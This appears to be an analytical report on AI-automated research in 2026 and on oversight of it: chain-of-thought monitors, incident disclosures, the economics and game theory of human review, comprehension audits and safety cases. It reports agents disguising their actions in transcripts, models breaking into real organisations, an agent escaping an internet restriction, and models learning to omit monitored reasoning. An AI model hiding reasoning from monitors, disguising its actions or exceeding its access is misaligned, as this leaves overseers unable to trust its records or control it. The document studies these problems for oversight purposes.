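Even before Astra, the reasoning could be hard to follow. Wijk and colleagues were sometimes unsure what parts of a passage meant. They first took "PHASEONE" to be a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was the name of one of the main organisers, an agent that gave hundreds of assignments to others. If experts could misread that, a monitor with a few seconds for each action could easily miss something subtler.

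Readable reasoning can also be misleading, because a model may write a tidy argument that leaves out what drove its decision. If developers train it to avoid reasoning that a monitor flags, it may learn to omit that reasoning from what it writes and still act the same way. Developers therefore have a reason not to train the model on the monitor's output, even though doing so would reduce the number of alerts.

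The rest of the record may be unreliable too. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had disguised some of what they did. These disguises were all small in scale, but they show that people reading a transcript may need to compare it with a separate record that the agent can't change.

A chain of thought that reveals a bad plan is useful evidence, but one that looks harmless is much weaker evidence that the agent has no such plan. For now, monitors that read chains of thought are still likely to catch more problems than monitors that don't. As models' reasoning gets harder to read, developers would need to rely more on limiting what agents can access, since a restriction works whether or not anyone understands why an agent tried to get past it.

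### Breaches during Anthropic's tests

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anadolu Agency reported that the breaches happened during misconfigured security tests dating back to April. The public learned of the earliest breach at least three months after it happened. The Hugging Face attack became public within a week, but in that case the victim could disclose it.

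Anthropic's explanation was then disputed. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces Nathan Calvin's list of complaints about the company. One is that Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. OpenAI, by contrast, described the Hugging Face attack as much as a failure of alignment as of security.

Both kinds of cause can contribute to the same incident. A badly configured test may give an agent access to a real company, and the agent may then go ahead instead of stopping to ask. If the developers correct only the configuration, the agent will still go ahead the next time somebody makes a mistake, but correcting only the agent relies on training to work perfectly. An organisation investigating itself also has a reason to blame whichever cause is cheaper to fix, so it helps to have somebody else examine the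 evidence.

Outsiders have begun to see a little more. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that on 16 September OpenAI released its first six reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and said it would publish such reports regularly. These would show what a company noticed and how long that took, but they can't include behaviour it missed.

In October METR published an outside review of Anthropic's argument that the risk from misaligned models is low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. According to thezvi's summary, the reviewers questioned some of the methods but agreed that the risk was low. They read Anthropic's account of monitors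 that had read the agents' transcripts, so they did not observe the agents' actions directly. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that, also in October, Anthropic gave METR researchers access to its systems comparable to an employee's. This should let them check some of the evidence themselves.

### What people could still stop

In 2026, people were often slow to notice what agents had done, but they could still stop the work once they knew. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks, a pause it announced on 18 August. In *Path to Astra*, the company says it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. These decisions delayed an important product, but they came weeks after the attack and months after the behaviour behind it had first appeared.

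OpenAI responded faster in September than in July, when it took more than five days to discover that the agents were its own. On 20 September, by OpenAI's account, an agent in a training run got past a restriction on internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September the company had said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press, however, connected the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. If the agent's escape was the trigger, OpenAI announced the general pause within five days of it.

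Then, on 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, after it didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is better evidence of control than either pause, because people acted on a test result before customers had the model. But keeping a model from the public removes only part of the danger, because the model can still do harm inside the company or escape from a test. An internal research model had driven the attack on Hugging Face.

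A single person can also stop something harmful without shutting everything down. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a software maintainer rejected malicious code. The maintainer only had to judge one proposed change before it entered the project, not follow everything an agent had done that day. One rejection doesn't show how often maintainers would catch such code, but it illustrates why requiring human approval at a few well-chosen points may protect people better than a screen showing thousands of agents at work.

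Halting a training run is in one respect easier than resuming it, because an executive can halt it without understanding what went wrong. OpenAI said in September that it would restart training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. To justify that confidence, its staff would need to know how often their monitors miss the behaviour they are supposed to catch, including when a model's reasoning is harder to read than its predecessors'.

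## Can developers in competition afford human review?

People can spend weeks staging misbehaviour and reading transcripts to find out how often monitors fail, while a rival can go on training. Any check that needs a person delays a developer in this way. The delay matters more as AI improves, because a week of human work is a larger share of a project that AI has shortened.

### The arithmetic of a slow step

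Suppose a research project takes 100 days when people do all the work, including ten days of judgement and review. The company reserves judgement and review for people, and AI does the rest in nine days instead of 90. The project now takes 19 days, so it runs about 5.3 times as fast as before, even though AI does its share ten times as fast.

More generally, let people keep a share *h* of the original work while AI does the rest *s* times as fast. A project that once took one unit of time now takes *h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*, so the overall speed-up is

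1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

As *s* grows, (1 − *h*)/*s* shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/*h*. If people keep a tenth of the work, the project can never run more than ten times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl first argued for machines with many processors. The table shows what a company gains by halving people's share.

| Speed of AI compared with people | Speed-up if people keep 10% | Speed-up if people keep 5% | Gain from halving their share |
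|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 | 1.9 | 5% |
| 10 times | 5.3 | 6.9 | 31% |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 16.8 | 83% |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 | 19.6 | 98% |

The reviewers in the last row may be just as useful as those in the first, but the company has far more reason to get rid of them because the rest of the work has become faster.

But the formula includes only the time that people take, not the time they save by catching mistakes. If the company also gives the ten days of judgement to AI, it saves nine days per project. Suppose reviewers would have caught a serious fault in one project out of ten. Review then saves time overall if such a fault would cause a delay of more than 90 days. A broken script wouldn't delay the company that long, but having to retrain a large model might. As AI gets faster, it also repairs many faults faster, which weakens this argument for review. Faster repair doesn't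 help with damage that can't be undone, such as a break-in at another company.

The formula also assumes that nothing else holds the project up. Suppose that 30 of the original 100 days are spent waiting for experiments to finish on the company's chips, 60 on work that AI can speed up and ten on human judgement. With AI ten times as fast, the project takes 46 days. Replacing the people with AI cuts that to 37, which makes the project 24% faster. If AI could speed up the 30 days of experiments too, replacing the people would make the project 90% faster. If people can review while the experiments run, they cause no delay.

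Experiments use a great deal of computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. But for now, the leading companies can get more chips by taking a larger share of the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of it at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together were probably using less than half. Once they use most of the supply, their computing can't grow much faster than chip production. Human review would then slow them down less than it does today.

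### What happened when output doubled

Anthropic has already reached the kind of limit Amdahl's law describes. It reports that human code review became "a new bottleneck" as its staff began to produce more code with Claude. It doesn't say how long changes wait for review or what it has done to shorten the wait.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides more detailed evidence from 802 developers at a company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the code changes merged per engineer within a year. The company put no limit on developers' use of AI. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2, and the company as a whole was producing 3.1 times as many as before.

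The number of people reviewing code grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as much to review. People reviewed 89% of changes at first and 68% by the end, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became thinner. The share of changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved in silence stayed at about half. Scaling these percentages to the growth in volume shows what happened to the amount of review:

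| For every 100 changes in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

Although the reviewers worked harder than before, nine times as many changes were merged without their review. The company measured success by the number of merged changes, including those nobody had read.

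The code didn't obviously get worse. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they weren't especially likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix. This is evidence that people had been reviewing more than ordinary software needs. But He and colleagues rule out only a sudden drop in quality, since their measures can miss security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. Also, a fault in customer-support software doesn't pass into the next generation of AI, as a fault in AI development could.

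The study is also limited as evidence about speed. It did not randomly assign developers to use AI, and the researchers' main estimate is that using AI raised a developer's output about 1.5-fold, with company-wide trends accounting for the rest of the doubling. They measure output by counting changes, which may not reflect how much the developers achieved.

Review may be even more limited where nobody employs the reviewers. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most changes people made with AI's help closed without any explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code got these changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than the projects' core members did. When people wrote changes without AI, it was the core members who got faster approval and less scrutiny. But people kept reviewing most ordinary changes in the public AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues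 studied, so a lack of review isn't inevitable.

A project can also accept less work. *The final bottleneck*, an engineer's essay, describes an open-source coding tool, Pi, whose maintainers automatically close changes from anyone they don't already trust and sometimes stop taking contributions altogether. This protects the reviewers' time. Pi's maintainers can wait, but a company that limits its agents' output to what its staff can read loses some of the speed it bought them for.

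### How strong is the feedback?

Removing people would matter much more if AI progress had reached what Cunningham and colleagues call *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which it keeps speeding up even if nobody adds researchers or chips. To see whether this is happening, they trace how an improvement in AI leads to further improvement. They measure improvement in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

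1. A model that is one point better makes research some percentage more productive.
2. In the past, the efficiency of AI algorithms has grown about as fast as research effort, so it eventually rises by roughly the same percentage.
3. Each 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the next model.

If the first step adds 15%, the third adds about one point (15 × 0.065), as much as the loop started with. If the first step adds more than that, each round produces a larger gain than the one before and progress accelerates by itself, while with less, the effect fades unless people keep adding resources.

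Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was still doubtful that AI helped engineers. In March, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4), so each point of improvement leads to a little under 0.6 of a further point. The fourfold estimate is probably too high, which would make the feedback even weaker.

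An average can hide a recent rise, however. Suppose productivity grew to only 1.5 times its starting level over the first ten points, then to four times that starting level over the last six. Each of those six points would have added about 18%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. Their threshold also depends on uncertain estimates, including a 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress.

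The newest evidence is METR's finding in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This doesn't contradict the calculation, because feedback that fades still adds to progress. According to a summary on the website Globaia, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR also saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how much delay human review causes.

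Human review slows research and also weakens the feedback from one AI improvement to the next. Suppose people keep a tenth of the work and AI does the rest ten times as fast as they would. Making AI another 10% faster then speeds up the whole project by only 4.5%. If AI is already 100 times as fast, the same improvement speeds up the project by only 0.8%. A fixed human share therefore weakens the feedback more and more as AI improves, and could prevent a runaway acceleration. This gives a company worried about losing control a reason to keep human review, but it gives a company determined to win a reason to remove it.

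### Is research faster with people in it?

Weston and Foerster claim that keeping people in AI research is faster as well as safer. The evidence supports them where people do work that AI can't yet do. In its latest figures, OpenAI estimates that agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help. They succeed in 79% of attempts to monitor a training run, but in only 25% of attempts to write the code that runs finished models for users. A company that dismissed its researchers today would almost certainly slow down. But people's advantage is shrinking, since the estimate for two-to-four-hour tasks was only 23% in March.

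The claim is much weaker for work that AI can already do and people only check. The customer-support company produced more code changes by letting people check a smaller share of them. Weston and Foerster could fairly reply that the number of code changes is the wrong measure, because they want better research rather than more of it. They expect the largest gains to come from rare new ideas, which people and AI may find sooner together. A company could test this by giving two teams the same computing budget, requiring human participation at every step in only one of them, and comparing the models they produce, but no published experiment has done so.

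### Two developers, one choice

A developer must consider what its rivals will do as well as what makes its own research better. Conitzer recounts Jacob Coxon's charge that OpenAI and Anthropic "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (May 2026) describes the race between those two as the most pivotal. It says that only five companies had been able to spend what a leading model costs, and that three of them were getting poor results for their money.

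A simple model with two developers shows how competition could push both into a choice that neither wants. Suppose that being first is worth 10 points. If both keep human review, or both drop it, they move at the same speed and can each expect 5. If only one drops it, that one gets ahead and can expect 9, leaving 1 for the other. Each developer that drops review also creates a risk of disaster that costs both of them 3 points. (All the numbers are invented.)

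| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | A: 5, B: 5 | A: −2, B: 6 |
| **A drops review** | A: 6, B: −2 | A: −1, B: −1 |

If B keeps review, A gets 6 by dropping it and 5 by keeping it. If B drops review, A gets −1 by dropping it too and −2 by keeping it. Dropping review is therefore A's *dominant* choice: it is better whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both drop review and get −1 each, although they would have got 5 each if both had kept it.

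Dropping review is the better choice here because a developer gains 4 points of the prize by doing so, whatever its rival does, and loses only 3 to the added risk. If the gain were only 2, because chips rather than people were holding up research, the developer would do better to keep review, whatever its rival did. The same would be true if it lost 5 points to the added risk. OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face attack show that a developer can lose weeks of training to an accident. But developers act on the risk they believe they are taking. If both expect to lose 3 points when they would really lose 5, both will drop review, against their own interests.

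The model also assumes that the developers choose once. If they choose again every few months and can see what the other did, A might gain a point by dropping review in the first round, but B would then drop it too, and A would get −1 a round instead of 5. This gives both a good reason to keep review. That reason no longer holds if they can't observe each other's review, or if A expects its first lead to be permanent, as a developer that believes in an intelligence explosion may.

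Anthropic has made its caution depend on its rivals. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safeguards it intends to have as its models become more capable. Anthropic had previously promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and Transformer reported that month that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

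Four months later Anthropic explained why it sees little use in pausing alone. A company can do so immediately, but this mostly changes who leads, and everyone may be less safe if the least cautious developers catch up. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The reasoning is sound if Anthropic really is more careful than whoever would overtake it. But every developer can believe that about itself, and if they all do, none will pause first. The change concerns full pauses in development, so it doesn't show that Anthropic has relaxed its everyday review.

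Competition hasn't eliminated safety work. In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6% of the computing that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety, according to Mint. For research driven by AI, the share was about 12%. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic considers both figures conservative and calls computing an imperfect measure, because some safety research depends more on people's expertise. That week may also have been atypical.

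A company that abandoned this safety work would have about 6% more computing for everything else, worth perhaps three weeks of research a year. That is much less than the 31% or 83% gain from halving people's share of the work, so competition probably threatens human review more than it threatens safety computing. By OpenAI's own records, the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment actually rose 77% between January and September, and grew fastest after the Hugging Face attack.

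### Proposals to slow down together

If every developer is willing to keep human review as long as the others do, an agreement to keep it could leave them all better off. In the summer of 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked governments to "pace" the development of the most advanced AI. Addressing governments made sense because a government can change the incentives for every developer in its territory at once.

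Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, agree that the evidence points to rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. They are less sure how much full automation would speed up AI's progress, how dangerous it would be, and whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. Their version of pacing would begin only when automated research crossed a threshold of severe risk. Companies would then have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They want governments to prepare now, partly because a frightened public might otherwise demand something cruder, such as a ban on new data centres. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

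In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked for government regulation and industry support for a broader slowdown, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. The news agency ANI described three steps: independent evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for anyone else. The second would require rivals to know whether a company is keeping its word, which an evaluator can tell them.

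Lifland and colleagues (2026) propose caps on computing power and a delay before new models may do AI research. A cap is relatively concrete, but it becomes less restrictive if algorithms keep improving. In one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use, the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a fixed cap would allow the equivalent of nine times as much computing after two years.

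Requiring developers to wait before using a new model for research would directly slow the feedback loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the time between an improvement in AI and the better research that results, and treats this delay as one of the factors that determine how quickly feedback becomes apparent. If a new model takes four months to build and developers must wait two more before using it for research, each round takes six months instead of four. If the wait applied to all developers, it would also remove much of the competitive disadvantage of human review. A company could spend those two months examining its new model without falling behind, since nobody could use their new models for research during that time anyway.

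In late November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies compare models by *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hoped the field could agree to common limits. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the disclosure, which also gave competitors useful information. Unlike a cap on computing, a limit on perplexity would take better algorithms into account. But perplexity covers only the first stage of training, and differences in how models divide up text make their scores hard to compare. Most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, came from later training, so OpenAI's own data show little difference in their perplexity, and a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed that progress.

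### Objections and the problem of checking

President Trump called fears about AI's risks "a hoax" and opposed new rules, Ghaffary reports. Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, argued that AI companies would pace themselves safely. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that labs should rely on independent evaluators and advisers. According to ETV Bharat, he also implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

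Zuckerberg's view is reasonable if unsafe models do enough harm to their own developers. In the two-developer model, a company that expects to lose 5 points through its own carelessness will keep human review even without an agreement. Meta's delay and OpenAI's pauses are evidence that companies sometimes make this calculation, but weaker evidence about harms that fall mainly on other people or appear only after a company has won. By mid-September the companies largely said they agreed about slowing down, as Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* observes, but it was far less certain that they would face anything beyond self-regulation.

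An agreement would also need a way to check that developers were complying. Anthropic points out that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, that its inputs have many ordinary uses, and that a developer who secretly continued while others paused could take the lead. Somebody would have to decide what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Countries have solved comparable problems, as in the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles, but they took decades to build the necessary systems and trust.

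Human review is among the hardest things to check. An inspector can count chips, measure a data centre's electricity use and look up when a model began doing research, but can't tell from a record of approvals how carefully anyone read the changes. Developers who want to protect review from competition might therefore do better to agree on a delay, which outsiders can verify, than to promise one another that their engineers will read carefully.

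## What rules could require human understanding and approval?

Outsiders can hardly check how carefully people review AI's work, but many scientists still want human approval to be a firm rule. In Beijing in March 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings of leading scientists from around the world, produced a list of things AI systems should never do. FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety* names Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the signatories, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. The list, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), says no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so it applies to models that help build their successors. Developers would have to show convincingly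 that they won't break it. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* adds that they must show this to their national authorities.

OpenAI has since accepted much of the principle. In September 2026 it wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe, and that any decision to pursue it must depend on keeping human control and on "informed democratic choices", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

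### What counts as approval?

Suppose agents make 5,000 changes to a company's training code in a month, and the company then uses the code to train a new model. People could approve every change, only the changes that affect safety, or just the decision to start training. Any of these might count as explicit human approval. Approving every change, at two minutes each, would take one person about a month of full-time work, while approving only the decision to train would take one signature. Requiring "assistance" makes the rule stricter, because somebody must also have taken part in the work, but an engineer who typed a one-line request could claim to have assisted.

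Bodkin and colleagues collect signs that companies are moving towards fewer, broader approvals. An OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" wrote that staff have "really no choice" but to ask another copy of GPT-6 Astra to read what the first produced. He thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool, has described a stage at which Claude starts most of the agents and people "monitor by exception". In July he said Anthropic was one stage short of that and "pushing toward" it.

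In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the criteria for meaningful approval are unclear. Their paper, which grew out of a workshop with 20 participants, focuses on what developers need to know. They recommend that by the time agents automate most of a company's research and engineering, its staff should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its models. Staff also shouldn't let AI assess the evidence for safety unless they have compelling reasons to trust the AI, since a misaligned agent could falsify an important experiment or hide a bug. By this standard, asking a second Astra to read the first one's work may be fine for an ordinary script but not for a safety test.

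The paper counts agents as having automated "most" of the work once a company would lose more productivity by giving them up than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. If agents make the staff *s* times as productive, the company would lose 1 − 1/*s* of its output by giving them up. If half the staff produce half the output, the company crosses the threshold at *s* = 2. METR's range for Anthropic's speed-up, 1.3 to 3, is only a rough guide to productivity, but it implies a loss of anywhere from 23% to 67%, so nobody could say whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Clymer and colleagues intend their thresholds to help people discuss the risks, not to trigger action automatically.

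### Doubts about drawing a line

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Twenty called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. But the interviewees were divided over "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments when an AI system crosses them.

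Even supporters of red lines thought them hard to specify. One forecaster said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the real danger. For example, it is easy to apply a rule that no agent may change training code without a signature, but a signature is weak evidence that the signer understood the change. No inspector could apply a rule against losing meaningful control, though it does describe the danger. It is also unclear what counts as self-improvement. For instance, an AI that makes a compiler (the program that turns code into machine instructions) more efficient slightly speeds up all the AI research that uses it.

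The researchers also expected problems with enforcement and timing. One at a leading company thought verifying that developers were complying would be "a nightmare". Another warned that a limit would block useful work if set too early and be useless if set too late.

A former researcher at one of these companies called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Red lines are crude because they ignore circumstances, but that is as much a reason to have them as to avoid them, since a company can't argue for an exception just before a launch.

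Almost all the researchers interviewed favoured transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how much research AI does. Such reports give people the information they need to intervene, but don't oblige anyone to act. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the interviews don't reliably show what the field thinks. They also took place before the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some of the researchers' views.

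### Examining the people

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield's comprehension audit avoids the problem of measuring the AI by testing the people responsible for its work. As Bodkin and colleagues describe it, an audit would go like this:

1. Choose a piece of work. Auditors based inside the company pick one "contribution", such as a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. It may consist of hundreds of code changes or agent runs, but somebody directed the work and accepted the result. The auditors pick some contributions at random and others because they are important or because nobody seems to have read them.
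2. Prepare quietly. The auditors study the code, experiments and records of decisions, and write their questions. They don't tell the team. They may drop a contribution if the records show that people understood it, unless they picked it at random.
3. Give short notice. The team learns of the audit when the auditors schedule the meeting, which should leave too little time to study work it never understood. If the meeting doesn't take place by the deadline, the work goes on hold until it does.
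4. Hold an oral examination. For about ninety minutes, the auditors ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way and how it could fail. The team may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or suggest answers. Anyone who learned an answer only after approving the work must say so.
5. Grade the team's understanding. The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and one critical gap is enough for a failure.
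6. Act on the grade. A conditional pass comes with a deadline for closing the gaps. After a failure, the team stops developing the contribution, and the company pauses every release that depends on it, even for internal use, until the auditors verify that the team now understands it. The team can appeal to a review board, but the halt stays in force meanwhile.

If a department keeps failing, it loses its right to release anything, and the company has to withdraw affected releases.

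Each important aspect of the work needs at least one team member who can answer questions about it, but no one has to know everything. The team needs a deep understanding of the design, the code and the process it followed, and reasonable familiarity with the results. The team doesn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because often nobody in the field can.

Suppose agents have rewritten the program that removes duplicate documents from a company's training data. The team explains the design well, but an auditor asks what happens to two medical leaflets that are identical except for the dose. Nobody knows, because the team only checked that the program was faster and removed more documents. The team fails the audit, since the program might be deleting the leaflet with the correct dose. Another team took a shortcut to meet a deadline but passes because it can explain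 exactly what it left out and what might go wrong. The audit tests whether people understand the work, not how good it is.

### How many audits are enough?

Auditors can examine only a small sample. If nobody understands a share *f* of a company's contributions, a random audit misses the problem with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that *n* independent audits find at least one case is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

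| Share of work that nobody understands | Chance that 17 audits find a case | Audits needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 99% | 17 |
| 10% | 83% | 44 |
| 5% | 58% | 90 |
| 1% | 16% | 459 |

Seventeen audits every three months would almost certainly expose a company whose staff no longer understood 25% of their work. But if all seventeen teams pass, the auditors can be 95% confident only that the share staff don't understand is below about 16%.

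These figures assume that auditors always recognise a lack of understanding. If teams successfully bluff four times in ten, a true share of 25% appears to be 15%, and the auditors need 29 audits instead of 17.

Random audits are also unlikely to find a single dangerous contribution. If there is one among 2,000, seventeen audits have less than a 1% chance of picking it. Bodkin and colleagues also want auditors to follow clues, such as agents' records showing that nobody inspected their output. But the main purpose of the audits is to catch a general loss of understanding before it leads to a disaster.

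One estimate is that a trial with 22 audits would take roughly 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. At that rate, 90 audits in a quarter would need about eight full-time auditors. A leading AI company could easily pay for that, although few people have the expertise. The estimate leaves out the time researchers would spend understanding all their work because any of it might come up in an audit. This may take more time than anything the estimate includes. The audits are meant to produce that extra understanding, but gaining it is slow, and competition pushes companies to remove slow human steps.

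### Would it work?

Nobody knows yet whether the method works, because it has no record of use in the real world. Bodkin and colleagues propose a trial in which a company would respond to the findings but wouldn't have to halt anything. They would check whether two auditors, grading separately, agree at least 90% of the time. They admit that if the trial finds few gaps in understanding, they won't be able to tell whether the staff understand their work or the examination is too easy. One way to find out would be to examine some engineers on projects they had no part in. If those engineers pass too, the examination is too easy.

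Even a well-designed examination depends on the examiners. An outside auditor who needs the company's money, or just its permission to come back, has a reason to be lenient. Bodkin and colleagues' best answer is to make audits mandatory and not let the company choose its auditor. That would require a law, and few organisations yet have the skills to do the work.

The standard could also fall over time. Teams don't have to understand deep learning better than the industry generally does, which is reasonable today. But if the industry came to understand its models less well, teams could know less and still pass. Auditors could guard against this by reusing some questions each year.

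A team can also fully understand its work and still approve something dangerous. The grading rules explicitly don't count errors of scientific judgement as failures of comprehension. This is sensible, because auditors would otherwise have to redo the research, but it means a pass is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

People who favour full automation will object that an AI reviewer may soon understand the work better than any person. Bodkin and colleagues would accept AI review in place of human understanding only if the developer first made a strong safety case for it. That puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the Beijing statement does.

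### Stopping a training run

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system or training run is acceptably safe. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). On 28 September 2026, soon after it paused the training of its most capable models, OpenAI proposed something similar for AI in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to predict than an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

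*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes who would decide. The people responsible for the run write the case, which covers how they train the model to behave, contain it and monitor it. Another staff member looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the people who wrote the case must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

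Giving each reviewer a veto makes it easier to stop a bad run, but people who read the same document and work for the same company may all miss the same flaws. The dissenting report helps by giving them a second view of the evidence.

The proposal also changes what happens when nobody reacts. In August OpenAI had already told its staff to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports. Under the September guidelines, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, whereas an on-the-loop process normally continues if its supervisor doesn't respond. This gives the company some of the protection of having a person in the loop without requiring anyone to approve every step. However, it fails if the monitor doesn't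 raise an alert or if a person acknowledges alerts without thinking.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not what a company does with a model afterwards, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its employees, and then to release. A committee of its foundation's board oversees the decisions, but no one outside OpenAI can block them. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi isn't sure the proposal would be enough but thinks it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully carried it out. He also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a shared standards body by early 2027.

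On 30 November OpenAI went further and proposed a rule for the whole industry in *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for a series of capability thresholds, which a developer could pass only by demonstrating sufficient safeguards. The main test for the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor the model. This would tie the requirement to the point where the danger increases, but OpenAI left open who would enforce it and what part governments would play.

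### Watching the developers

Embedding evaluators in AI companies would let outsiders follow these decisions continuously. Under Dario Amodei's September plan, the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in committing to this. Evaluators with this access could read a safety case, talk to the person who wrote the dissenting report and see whether managers ignored the report. Neither company has promised to let them test how well its staff understand the work, or given them power to stop it.

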